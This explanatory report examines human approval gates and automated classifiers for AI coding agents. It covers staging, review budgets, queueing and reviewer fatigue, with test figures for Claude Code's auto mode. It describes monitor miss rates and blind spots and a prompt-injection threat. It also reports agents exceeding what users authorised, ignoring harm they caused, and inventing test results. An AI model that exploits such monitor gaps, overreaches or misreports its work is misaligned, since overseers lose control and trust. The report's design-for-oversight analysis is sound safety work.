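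If mistakes are easy to undo, the agent can act first and let people check afterwards. Systems that can't undo an action can often delay its final effect. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* calls this write staging. The agent creates a draft or pending record, which becomes official only when someone or something commits it. The user can discard a wrong draft without changing the official record.

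*Shall We Approve?* (2026), a comparison of approval systems for coding agents, includes one called YoloFS that blocks nothing. After every command, the agent receives a summary of what changed and tools to inspect and reverse the changes. The user gets the staged changes at the end. Reviewing them together can replace dozens of requests and shows how the changes combine. But staging only covers what the system can hold back, so it suits files better than messages or payments.

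Later review needs a schedule, because people easily forget work that has already gone through. Someone might check a random one in twenty actions and every unusual one, early enough to reverse them. If the sample contains more mistakes than expected, *p* was too low and the organisation can repeat the calculation. Sampling can't prevent the mistakes it finds, though, and a random one in twenty will probably miss a single disastrous action.

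*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* describes a public-sector organisation that moved from approval to selective checking. Its agent read each incoming document, chose the department responsible, wrote a summary and emailed the document to that department. In the original design, an expert approved every dispatch. The designers removed that step once the software had improved enough that it rarely misdirected documents. The production system sends a document to an expert only when the software's confidence falls below a set threshold.

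The designers decided against write staging because a person received every email and could notice a mistake. This is a reasonable use of the sorting criteria, but it assumes that a document sent to the wrong department does little harm, which may not be true of a confidential one. The arrangement also depends on the software reporting lower confidence when it is wrong. Mistakes made with high confidence never trigger a request for help, so the organisation would need to check a sample of high-confidence dispatches too. The paper gives no error rates from before or after the change.

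### AWS's tiers

AWS publishes two different schemes for deciding how much approval an action needs. One, *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, has three tiers based on impact and reversibility. Low-risk, reversible actions run autonomously. Medium-risk actions also run, but the agent notifies an operator. High-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. Software enforces the tiers before the agent can act, and an automated filter removes clear violations so that people see mainly the ambiguous cases.

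The baseline in AWS's security guidance is stricter. An agent can read without approval, but even a low-risk change needs one reviewer, and payments, deletions and external messages need more demanding approval, possibly from several people. A coding agent might make 500 small edits a day. If each resembled the configuration change above, reviewing them all would cost $1,500 and prevent about $60 of losses. A team that adopted this baseline for a coding agent would immediately need the narrow allow rules that AWS offers as exceptions.

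The three-tier scheme is closer to the expected-loss rule, but it still sends every irreversible action to a person, including a routine confirmation email that would do little harm if wrong. Its middle tier relies on someone reading notifications, which may be no easier than reading requests. A notification is useful if it arrives while the operator can still reverse the action, so this tier suits actions that can be undone for a while, such as a deletion that takes effect after a day.

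Both documents address what happens when nobody answers a request, which the arithmetic leaves out. AWS recommends a time limit, after which the request goes to another reviewer or the system falls back to a safe default, usually blocking the action. Silence should never count as approval. Playtech.ro's *Amazon spune că omul nu trebuie să aprobe fiecare pas al AI-ului* reports that Eric Brandwine, a senior engineer in Amazon's security organisation, also argues for fewer manual approvals and tighter permissions.

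### How Claude Code's auto mode divides the work

Claude Code's auto mode combines several of these routes. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it as a preview on 24 March and announced general availability on 10 July. In August, the company began making it the default on its individual and team plans. From version 2.1.283, it is the built-in default on every plan and provider for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) gives the same default for version 2.1.322, as of 12 November.

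Sessions that run without a person present, through the `claude -p` command or Anthropic's software development kit, are an exception. In current versions they start in Manual mode unless someone chooses otherwise, as do sessions in organisations with Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law. Users can keep a different default, and administrators can turn auto mode off.

The user's own rules come first. A deny rule blocks an action, and an ask rule sends it to the user. The remaining actions pass through three tiers, as Anthropic describes them:

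1. **Fixed permissions.** Tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and text searches, run immediately. So do actions covered by the user's narrow allow rules. Auto mode suspends rules broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code.
2. **Edits inside the project.** The agent can write and edit most files in the project folder, because the developer can review and reverse the changes through version control.
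3. **The classifier.** A separate model reviews everything else, including most shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it flags an action, the second reviews the same material and reasons through the decision. In Anthropic's tests, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding the second cut this to 0.4% but raised the share of real overreaching actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for far fewer interruptions, and every setting of an approval gate involves the same tradeoff.

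The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages the agent has read. This prevents the agent from arguing for its action and keeps hostile text in a web page from reaching the classifier directly. However, the classifier also lacks context it may need. If the agent tries to cancel job "abc123", the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked that name up or made it up.

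AWS is more cautious about using a model in this role. It advises using fixed rules to determine an action's risk, with a language model's opinion as an optional extra that the rules check again. Auto mode uses fixed rules for its early tiers but relies on a model for the most doubtful actions. Fixed rules are predictable, but they can't easily tell whether "clean up old branches" included the remote ones. Anthropic says the classifier would block deleting the remote branches because the instruction was vague and the action destructive.

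When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user. The user can't change these thresholds. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. If nobody is available to ask, the action doesn't run, though the agent may continue with other work. Anthropic says that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the organisation's systems, which an administrator can supply. They could also mean that the agent keeps trying to do something it shouldn't. Users have good reason to read these requests, because each one follows several blocks.

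### What the tests of auto mode measured

Anthropic has published several results for auto mode, and they answer different questions.

| Test material | Result |
|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls from Anthropic employees' sessions | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| 52 real overreaching actions that employees refused or that someone flagged later | 17% missed |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | 5.7% missed |
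| The 1,053 plainly dangerous commands from the experiment with paid testers | 89% blocked |
| Real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety system had flagged | Serious unrequested harm in 2.4%, compared with 6.3% under manual approval |

Auto mode needlessly blocked about 40 of the 10,000 ordinary tool calls. A rate that low can still affect many sessions. If each harmless action has an independent 0.4% chance of being blocked, a session with 26 of them has about a 10% chance of at least one block. The payroll company Gusto found a block in roughly 10% of its sessions, and Vorwerck presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. It may be, but wrongful blocks alone could produce a similar figure, so Gusto would need to check how many of its blocks were correct.

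The 52 overreaching actions are the hardest test, because the agent was trying to help and had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Judging whether a user has authorised an action is difficult for software as well as people. The classifier missed about nine of the 52, but the sample is so small that the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 30%.

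The 89% does not show an improvement on the 83% of overreaching actions that auto mode caught, because the 1,053 commands were clearly dangerous and catching them required less judgement about what the user wanted. Anthropic also changed the classifier between the two tests. The August test does allow a direct comparison with people, who refused 13.6% of the same commands.

It also shows that those people would have added little as a second check. Auto mode let 116 of the commands through, and the testers who saw those commands refused only 6, or about 5%. Auto mode and the testers together would have stopped 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. The estimate is rough, since 6 out of 116 is compatible with a true rate between 2% and 11%, and a careful specialist might do much better. But an organisation that puts a person behind an automated reviewer should measure how often that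 person catches what the software misses, because this rate may be well below the person's overall catch rate.

The flagged sessions come closest to showing what happens in real use. Anthropic had a model grade each one for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm without an explicit request was more than twice as common in manually approved sessions.

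However, users chose their own modes, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work, for which Anthropic recommends it, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference auto mode caused. The sessions also came only from accounts that had agreed to share data, and only from those that an automated system had already flagged, so the 2.4% is not the chance of serious harm in an ordinary session.

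The results can still be used to estimate losses. In the earlier example of 1,000 actions a month, 10 of them bad at $5,000 each, a reviewer who caught 13.6% of the bad actions left an expected loss of $43,200. An automated reviewer that missed 17% of them would leave about $8,500 and wrongly block about four harmless actions. This estimate assumes the organisation's bad actions resemble those in Anthropic's sample. The organisation could test that assumption by replaying its own past mistakes and near misses through the automated reviewer, just as it would test a person with seeds.

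### Remaining misses and high-stakes work

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he objects that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through and that the claims need more independent confirmation. He worries most about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in material that it reads. An 11% miss rate is less reassuring against an attacker than against ordinary mistakes, because an attacker can try repeatedly and look for whatever the classifier misses. Willison would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

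Anthropic commissioned an outside test of prompt injection. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even with permission checks bypassed, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the test shows little about what the classifier added. The ten runs of each scenario also repeated the same attack, so the test covered only 72 distinct scenarios, and as many as 4% of comparable scenarios could still succeed. The evaluators didn't show Anthropic the scenarios beforehand, which makes the result more credible than an internal test. It doesn't fully meet Willison's request, though, because Anthropic commissioned the work and published the results.

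The arithmetic also supports his preference for limiting access. An automated reviewer that catches 89% of bad changes would reduce the database change's expected loss from $500 to $55. A limit that keeps every mistake below $1,000 would reduce it to $10 without a reviewer, and using both would reduce it to about $1. The limit also keeps working if an attacker gets past the reviewer. Anthropic says that defences based on a model's judgement will never be fully effective and can't be relied on alone.

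For high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves. This seems to conflict with an experiment in which people missed more than 86% of dangerous commands. The advice makes sense if, unlike in the experiment, the reviewer gets only a few requests, knows the system and has time to think. Vorwerck describes a cloud engineer at Gusto who works this way. He uses auto mode for most tasks, but when a session can change live infrastructure, he switches out of it and checks each tool call by hand.

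Users can also stay in auto mode and write ask rules for particular actions, such as deployments. In the order Anthropic documents, the first matching step decides, so an action that matches an ask rule apparently goes to the person instead of the classifier. The rule then makes the action safer only if the person catches more than the classifier would. An organisation that wants both checks can build its own gate in the order AWS recommends, where software filters requests before a person sees them. It can then measure the benefit of asking by counting only the problems that the person catches and the software missed.

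## Calculating how many requests a reviewer can read

The expected-loss rule weighs one action at a time, so it can justify more requests in a day than anybody has time to read. An organisation also needs a review budget, which is the number of requests a reviewer can read properly in a given period:

review budget = (minutes available × share kept after slack) ÷ minutes per proper reading.

Suppose a developer has 60 minutes a day for approvals and takes 3 minutes on average to read a request properly. She plans to fill only 70% of the hour, because requests arrive in bursts and some take much longer than others. She therefore has time for (60 × 0.7) ÷ 3 = 14 requests a day.

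If her agent takes 600 actions a day, 14 requests cover 2.3% of them. If a quarter of the actions required her approval, she would get 150 requests a day, and even if she used the whole hour she would have only 24 seconds for each. Reading all 150 properly would take seven and a half hours.

If the expected-loss rule still justifies 40 requests a day, the organisation should keep those that save the most per minute of reading and protect the other actions in other ways. A two-minute review that prevents $300 of expected loss saves $150 a minute, while a ten-minute review that prevents $400 saves $40 a minute, so the organisation should keep the shorter one if there isn't time for both.

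Many existing systems would exceed this budget if their agents were busy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. An agent that took 600 steps a day and stopped after every ten would need 60 interventions, more than four times the budget, though some might take less time than an approval.

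A more selective gate can need far fewer requests. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested designs that require approval only at certain steps, using 97 harmless tasks from AgentDojo, a standard set of office-style tasks for agents. The designs produced 0.75 requests per task on average, so a budget of 14 requests a day would cover about 18 such tasks. The approvers were simulated, so this figure doesn't measure how well people would answer the requests.

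Google uses a similar calculation for the engineers who respond when its services fail. According to Google's *Being On-Call*, an incident takes six hours on average, so an engineer on a 12-hour shift can handle at most two. The six hours include finding the cause, fixing it and writing it up. A review budget should likewise count everything a request leads to, such as consulting a colleague or explaining a refusal to the agent. Google wants a typical day to have no incidents, and it expects corrective measures if a team exceeds the limit of two for a quarter.

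### How long a proper reading takes

The organisation can take the reading time for the budget from the timed readings it used to check the approval log. It should use their mean, because the budget depends on the total reading time. If eight requests take one minute each and two take 11 minutes each, the median is one minute but the mean is three. A budget based on the median would allow 42 requests a day, which would take more than two hours to read.

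"Proper" also needs a standard, because longer readings catch more problems up to a point. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, represent this with a curve for the share of errors that a reviewer misses after spending time *r* on an AI's output:

share missed = *m*∞ + (*m*₀ − *m*∞) × e^(−*κr*).

Here *m*₀ is the share of bad requests missed with no reading, *m*∞ is the share missed however long the reviewer reads, and *κ* is her skill at checking. Each extra minute helps less than the one before. Suppose that *m*₀ is 100%, *m*∞ is 10%, and *κ* is 1 per minute. The table uses the 42 minutes left after slack.

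| Time per request | Catch rate | Requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| 24 seconds | 30% | 105 |
| 1 minute | 57% | 42 |
| 3 minutes | 86% | 14 |
| 6 minutes | 90% | 7 |

If the organisation needs a catch rate of 80%, this reviewer has to spend about 2.2 minutes on each request, so three minutes leaves some margin. Spending six minutes instead of three would halve the number of requests the reviewer can read and raise the catch rate by only four percentage points.

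These numbers are invented, and the curve is a reasonable assumption, not a measurement. It probably overstates how much reviewers catch in very short readings, since a reviewer may need 20 seconds to work out what a request is about. An organisation can estimate its own curve by giving reviewers seeded requests with different time limits and recording how many they catch.

An organization should measure decision times on the screen its reviewers use. Hossain and colleagues recorded decision times separately for four versions of an approval screen, two of which showed the same facts arranged differently. Times from one layout may not hold for another, so the organization should measure again after a redesign.

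Reviewers may also have to correct mistakes they missed. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's illustrations, a review takes 30 minutes and 15% of the tasks come back as errors that the same team must correct, so the average task takes 51 minutes of human time. A team that budgeted only for the reviews would run out of time well before finishing the day's tasks.

### Peaks and queues

Requests rarely arrive evenly. An agent may work alone for an hour and then raise five requests in two minutes. Bartolucci and Vivo use a standard result from the mathematics of queues to calculate how long work waits before a person starts on it. For one reviewer,

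average wait = [*ρ* ÷ (1 − *ρ*)] × [(1 + *v*²) ÷ 2] × average reading time,

where *ρ* is the share of the reviewer's available time that requests take up, and *v* is the standard deviation of reading times divided by their mean. In the review budget, *ρ* is the share kept after slack. With an average reading time of three minutes and *v* equal to 1, the waits are as follows.

| Share of time in use | Average wait |
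|---|---|
| 50% | 3 minutes |
| 70% | 7 minutes |
| 80% | 12 minutes |
| 90% | 27 minutes |
| 95% | 57 minutes |

The wait rises steeply as the reviewer's spare time runs out, and at 100% it grows without limit. Planning for 70% is therefore a compromise between wasted reviewer time and long waits. A team whose agents can do other work while they wait could plan for a higher percentage.

The formula assumes that the reviewer is always on duty and that requests arrive at random at a steady average rate. If the reviewer reads for only one hour a day, most requests wait for that hour, however much slack there is. Requests also wait longer when they arrive in bursts. A common approximation replaces the 1 in the formula with a measure of how irregular the arrivals are. If that measure is 4, the average wait at 70% rises from 7 minutes to 17.5.

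A few slow requests can delay everything behind them. If every request took exactly three minutes to read, the wait would be only 3.5 minutes when the reviewer is busy 70% of the time. Bartolucci and Vivo compare steady work that averages an hour per task with variable work that averages 51 minutes. Waits are longer for the variable work unless more than about three tasks arrive every four hours. A team could reduce these delays by moving slow requests, such as a change to a whole database, to a separate scheduled slot.

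Slack also prevents a busy day from disrupting the rest of the week. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for reviewing AI output in fields where errors are costly, caps the time reviewers spend in each period and carries unfinished work forward:

backlog at the end of the day = max(0, backlog from yesterday + new work − cap).

Suppose the developer's requests arrive unevenly over a week but average 14 a day, which take 42 minutes to read. The table compares her backlog if she has an hour a day for reading with her backlog if she has only 42 minutes.

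| Day | New reading | Left over with 60 minutes a day | Left over with 42 minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 30 minutes | 0 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 84 minutes | 24 minutes | 42 minutes |
| Wednesday | 51 minutes | 15 minutes | 51 minutes |
| Thursday | 18 minutes | 0 | 27 minutes |
| Friday | 27 minutes | 0 | 12 minutes |

With the full hour, she clears Tuesday's peak by Thursday. Without slack, she ends the week with requests still waiting.

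The cap protects her only if unfinished requests can wait. If she must finish everything on the day it arrives, she needs a further margin for readings that take longer than expected, and *Flow-by-Flow* recommends sizing that margin to the error in the estimates. If requests take four minutes instead of three, 14 of them fill 56 of her 60 minutes, leaving only four for a burst of requests. A separate lane for urgent requests needs its own limit too, or a second queue will form there.

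Long queues may also change how carefully people read. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer glances at each piece of AI output, estimates the chance that it contains an error, and checks it only if that chance exceeds

threshold = *θ* ÷ (*κ* × *K*),

where *K* is the cost of an error that escapes and *θ* is the cost of delaying everything else in the queue. As the queue grows, *θ* rises, so the reviewer passes more work unchecked and spends less time on the rest.

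In one of their calculations, risky drafts become more common. Checking them takes time, so the queue lengthens, and the chance of error above which the reviewer checks a draft rises from about 11% to about 33%. She therefore stops checking drafts with a one-in-four chance of error and approves them. The result comes from a model rather than observed reviewers, but it matches what the developer told Salerno and colleagues about approving requests in a rush to deliver. The busiest periods, such as an outage or the end of a financial quarter, are often also the riskiest.

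An organisation can lower *θ* by making delays less disruptive, for example by giving the agent another task while a request waits. According to Google's *Dealing with Interrupts*, the company's teams keep an expected response time for interruptions. With a similar target for approval requests, developers would know when to expect an answer. Reid and colleagues recommend a written maximum load for each reviewer, risk tier and period. They would track the age of the oldest requests, the number of approvals per hour and the catch rate on seeded tests. When the load exceeds the maximum, the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers.

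### Adding reviewers

A queue stays under control only if reviewers can, on average, finish requests faster than they arrive. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) gives the condition for a team of *k* people:

requests per hour ÷ (*k* × requests each person can finish per hour) < 1.

A contributed post on HackerNoon gives an example of 50 agents that each make 20 tool calls an hour. If 10% of those calls need approval, people receive 100 requests an hour, which the post estimates would occupy more than three full-time employees. That implies about two minutes per request and no pauses. At three minutes per request, each hour's requests would take 300 minutes to read. Five people would be fully occupied, and the queue would still grow. To keep 30% of reviewers' time free, the organisation would need eight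 people.

Those eight people would each spend the whole eight-hour day reading requests and would answer about 100. If the organisation limits each reviewer to 14 a day, it needs 58 people for the same 800 requests. At that scale, requiring approval for a smaller share of actions is nearly always cheaper than hiring.

HackerNoon also argues that extra approvers weaken responsibility, because each assumes somebody else will catch the problem. This is a fair objection to having several people approve the same request. It applies less to dividing the requests among them, since each request still has one reviewer. However, a reviewer who sees only part of an agent's work may miss a harmful sequence of steps.

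Sharing one queue does reduce waiting. In the earlier example, if two reviewers had separate queues and were each busy 70% of the time, requests would wait seven minutes on average. If both took the next request from a shared queue, the average wait would fall to about three minutes. Teams therefore have to choose between shorter waits and reviewers who know the project. For agents that work on long, connected tasks, it is probably better to give each project its own reviewer and have a colleague ready to help when requests peak.

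Software can also match requests to people. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called DeCCaF, which predicts how likely each reviewer is to judge a given case correctly. It then assigns a whole batch of cases so that the team makes the fewest serious errors without exceeding anyone's limit. The limits apply to short periods such as a day, because a monthly limit of 280 requests would allow 100 to arrive in one afternoon.

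Alves and colleagues tested the system on synthetic bank account applications, about 1% of them fraudulent, with teams of nine simulated fraud analysts. The system reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. But it learned from about 2,900 past decisions per analyst. A reviewer who answers 14 requests a day would take more than 200 working days to make that many. Most organisations would do better to start with a simple rule, such as sending database changes to people who know the database.

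The choice of agent also affects how many reviewers are needed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. For each to reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. An organisation that chose between them on accuracy alone could end up needing about a third more reviewing.

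### Turan's model of a reviewer who tires

The review budget assumes that a reviewer reads the fourteenth request as well as the first. Research on "learning to defer" (training software to decide which cases to pass to a person) long made a similar assumption. DeCCaF limits how many cases each person receives, but its simulated analysts do not get tired.

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026). Their system, FALCON, counts the cases a person has already handled and uses that number when deciding whether to send another. As motivation, they cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when a typical load was 50.

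FALCON simulates people whose accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then falls along an S-shaped curve. One of them starts at 90% accuracy, peaks near 100% after the first 5% of a session, and declines towards 70%. In a session of 100 cases, this person would be about 85% accurate by the 38th. Everyone's accuracy resets before the next session, as if after a night's sleep. In tests with these simulated people, FALCON classified images more accurately than systems that ignored fatigue.

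Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, applied both ideas to approval gates for AI agents. The study uses 125 actions that a coding agent might take, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. Software gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100 and sends those above a threshold to a reviewer. The reviewer's reliability, the chance that she stops a dangerous action, depends on her load, which is how many requests she has already received:

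*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − *C*)).

*C* is the reviewer's capacity, the number of requests she can handle before her reliability begins to fall. With *C* = 25, she is 100% reliable for the first 25 requests, 80% at the 35th and 50% at the 50th. From the 65th onwards she is 20% reliable, meaning she stops one dangerous action in five.

Turan then varied the threshold to find the share of actions that software should send her. Dangerous actions run without a request if it sends too few, but she tires and approves them if it sends too many.

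| Capacity *C* | Best share to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything is sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, the best policy sends 64% of the actions to the reviewer and lets 42% of the dangerous ones through. Sending everything lets 57% through, so in this model more review can make the system less safe.

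Turan assumed the fatigue in this model, so the figures of 25 requests, 2 percentage points and 20% don't come from observing reviewers. Turan says the result follows from the assumptions. Fitting the formula to real reviewers could produce a different curve and a different best share.

The risk labels are uncertain too. Turan was the only person who labelled the 125 actions. To see how much reviewers might disagree, Turan had a language model relabel them in three personas, one cautious, one pragmatic and one concerned with strict compliance. The cautious persona labelled 45 actions safe, and the pragmatic one labelled 87 safe. Agreement among the personas was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their majority verdict matched Turan's label for 74% of the actions.

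Such disagreement affects the study's accuracy. Within an organisation, disagreement about which actions deserve refusal also makes it impossible to calculate what share of the bad ones a gate covers.

The 64% shouldn't be used as a target. Two-thirds of the test actions counted as dangerous, compared with perhaps one in a hundred on an ordinary day. Most of the dangerous ones were actions Turan thought a person should check, and a careful reviewer might rightly approve some of them. The scoring software was also weak on these hard cases. To catch every dangerous action, it had to send the reviewer nearly every safe one too. With better software or an ordinary mix of work, the optimal share should be much smaller.

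### A gate with 150 requests or 20

Turan's formula can be applied to the agent that takes 600 actions a day. Suppose a gate on a quarter of them produces 150 requests, which include 98% of the dangerous actions, spread evenly through the day. With *C* = 25, the reviewer's reliability adds up as follows:

- The first 25 requests each have a reliability of 1, for a total of 25.
- Over the next 40, reliability falls steadily from 0.98 to 0.2, for a total of 23.6.
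- The last 85 each have a reliability of 0.2, for a total of 17.

The average is 65.6 ÷ 150, or about 0.44. The gate therefore stops 0.98 × 0.44, or about 43% of the dangerous actions.

Now suppose the organisation sends the reviewer only the 20 riskiest actions, and these include 80% of the dangerous ones. She can read all 20, so she stops every dangerous action among them, or 80% of the total. The other 20% go ahead without her review.

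The smaller gate works better as long as its 20 requests include more than about 43% of the dangerous actions. That threshold rises if reviewers tire more slowly.

| Reliability lost with each request after the 25th | Stopped by the gate with 150 requests, and so the break-even for the gate with 20 |
|---|---|
| 2 percentage points | 43% |
| 1 percentage point | 53% |
| 0.5 percentage points | 72% |
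| None | 98% |

The break-even point doesn't depend on Turan's assumption that a fresh reviewer is perfect. If she caught only half of the dangerous actions when fresh and tired at the same relative rate, each gate would stop half as many.

Whether the smaller gate is better depends on which requests it keeps, as well as on fatigue. If the organisation chose 20 of the 150 requests at random, they would include on average only 13% of the dangerous actions, and even a perfect reviewer could stop no more than those. In the simulations in *Approve What, Exactly?*, the ranking of approval policies changed with the assumed level of fatigue, and fewer requests helped only when the remaining ones were those that mattered.

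Twenty actions picked at random from all 600 would include about 3% of the dangerous ones, so reaching 43% requires a selection about 13 times better than chance. That seems achievable, since Anthropic's automated reviewer caught most real overreaching actions while blocking few ordinary ones, but another organisation's bad actions may be harder to recognise.

An organisation can test how well it selects actions for review by ranking a typical day's actions together with known bad ones from its past, then counting how many of the bad ones reach the top 20. If 12 of 20 bad actions do, the estimated share caught is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of 36% to 81%. The lower end is below the break-even point, so the organisation should test more cases before relying on the smaller gate.

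The order of the requests also matters. If the reviewer could read all 150 with the riskiest first, she would stop the same 80% while fresh and about another 6% later, so the larger gate would stop slightly more than the smaller one. In this model, routine requests do harm only when they come before dangerous ones, so a reviewer who returns to a backlog should start with the riskiest. But the extra 130 requests would take six and a half hours to read properly, and an agent's requests usually arrive in the order of its work rather than in order of risk.

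Even 20 requests exceed the budget of 14. At three minutes each, they fill the whole hour, so the reviewer would need about 86 minutes a day to keep her slack. A reviewer has two limits, one set by her time and one by how soon her attention fades, and the lower one should determine how many requests she receives. An organisation can measure the time limit in an afternoon, but measuring the attention limit takes much longer because it requires seeded tests at different times of day.

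### Whether a small number is enough

A small number of requests makes careful reading possible but doesn't ensure it. Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. If the reviewer with 20 requests refused dangerous ones at that rate, she would stop about 14% of the dangerous actions (80% × 17%) instead of the 80% in Turan's model.

Suppose reviewers catch 17% of dangerous actions over the first 50 requests and 5% after that, roughly as Anthropic's testers did. A gate with 150 requests would then stop about 9% of the dangerous actions. The smaller gate would stop more if it included more than about half of them, but more than 85% would run with either gate. Having fewer requests to answer also didn't reduce how much overreach Yan's participants approved.

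An organisation that reduces its requests to fit the budget should therefore measure the catch rate again before it relies on the gate.

There are still good reasons to keep the number small. An attacker can hide a harmful request among many routine ones. A small, well-chosen gate also makes bad requests a larger share of the total, which should weaken the low-prevalence effect. If 6 of the day's 600 actions are bad, they make up about 4% of the 150 requests but 24% of the 20.

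Reviewers could also get out of practice if requests are very rare. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, people need about three to ten cases in a session of 100 to reach their best, so someone who answers two requests a day would never finish warming up. The loss in these simulations is usually modest, often about 10 percentage points, and much smaller than the later loss from fatigue. But the warm-up is also an assumption, and it describes a single session, not what a reviewer forgets over months.

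Reid and colleagues worry about that longer decline and suggest reserving some decisions for people, even when software could make them, so that reviewers stay engaged and keep their skills. For a reviewer who gets only a few requests a week, the organisation could add practice cases drawn from past mistakes and near misses, with an explanation after each answer. Practice cases take as long to read as real requests, so they must count towards the reviewer's limit. A reviewer with room for 14 requests might get 12 real ones and two practice cases, while one whose agent sends few requests could spend most of her review time on practice without exceeding her limit.

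## Writing requests that a person can judge

Even a reviewer who gets only 14 requests a day, with three minutes for each, can't judge a request that consists of just the command `python3 setup.py`. The script it runs might install a few packages or delete her documents. She can open the script and read it if it is short and she knows Python, but otherwise she has to guess.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, use this command as an example of a request that looks routine but lets any code in the script run. They studied 290 public reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents mishandling files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 identified a weakness without showing that it had caused harm. They traced the reports to causes in the model, the software around it and the user's review, and many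 had more than one cause.

Problems with user review were a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, actions went ahead under automatic approval, for example because the user had turned on a "YOLO mode" that skips approval requests. In 31, the request didn't include enough information for the user to make a decision. The two figures total 111, so at least six reports involved both problems.

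Better wording could therefore have helped directly in at most 31 of the 105 cases. It might have helped indirectly in others if, as Zhong and colleagues believe, frequent, uninformative requests drive people to approve everything automatically. The reports can't show how often unclear requests cause harm, since people rarely file a report when they read a request and refuse it.

Some requests are hard to read even when the action is trivial. In another of the study's examples, a user asks Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace the word "hello" in one file. Codex's approval request shows a line of shell code that checks whether the file exists, makes the replacement and searches the file. Codex also offers to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that can edit any file the user can. A request that read "Change 'hello' to 'replaced' in this file" would have been much easier to judge, and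 it would have been much safer to limit the permission to that file.

### Rewriting a request to run a setup script

To decide whether to approve an action, a reviewer needs to know its effect in plain words, what it affects, whether anyone can undo it, how it follows from the instruction, and what happens if she refuses. A request that shows only the command `python3 setup.py` gives her none of this information.

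Suppose a user tells an agent, "Get the invoice importer running on my laptop." The agent downloads the program and asks to run its setup script. A better approval gate would first run the script in a staging area, where software holds back every change to the laptop's files. The script could contact only the site that hosts Python packages. The user would then be asked whether to keep the results.

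| What the user needs to know | Line in the new request | Where the line comes from |
|---|---|---|
| How the action follows from the instruction | You asked: "Get the invoice importer running on my laptop." | The user's message, word for word |
| The effect | The setup script installed the importer and set it to start whenever you open a terminal. | The changes recorded in staging |
| What it touches | It added 214 files to the folder `invoice-importer` and one line to `.zshrc`, a settings file outside that folder. | The changes recorded in staging |
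| Whether anyone can undo it | Your own files are unchanged so far. If you keep the changes, you can reverse them later by deleting the folder and the added line. | The staging software |
| What happens on refusal | The software discards the changes. The agent may propose another way to install the importer, but must ask again before changing anything outside the folder. | The gate's own rules |
| The exact action | `python3 setup.py` (open the script, the added line or the full list of files) | The log of tool calls |

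The original request contained only the command in the last row. The new one lets the user see that she asked for a working importer but didn't ask for it to start every time she opens a terminal. The gate should let her keep the folder and reject the extra line.

This request would be hard to write without running the script first, because a script's text may not show everything it will do. Staging also means that the script runs only once and the user keeps the results she has reviewed, so the script can't pass a trial and then do harm in a second run.

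YoloFS, the system by Zhong and colleagues that stages an agent's changes, also asks the user before a program reads sensitive files, because nobody can undo a password leak. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. Agents that received a list of each command's changes noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, so a user would have had to spot them in the final review.

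Staging can't hold back an email or a payment, so the request should show the actual recipient and text or amount, and state plainly that the action is final.

### Who supplies the facts

The lines in the table come from the user's own words, the gate's rules and records of what the script did, because an agent's description of its own work may be wrong. Among those of the 290 reports that revealed how the agent reacted to the harm, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% and gave a false account, such as invented test results, in another 11%. An attacker could also exploit a reviewer's reliance on the agent's description. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks that present reviewers with harmless-looking summaries.

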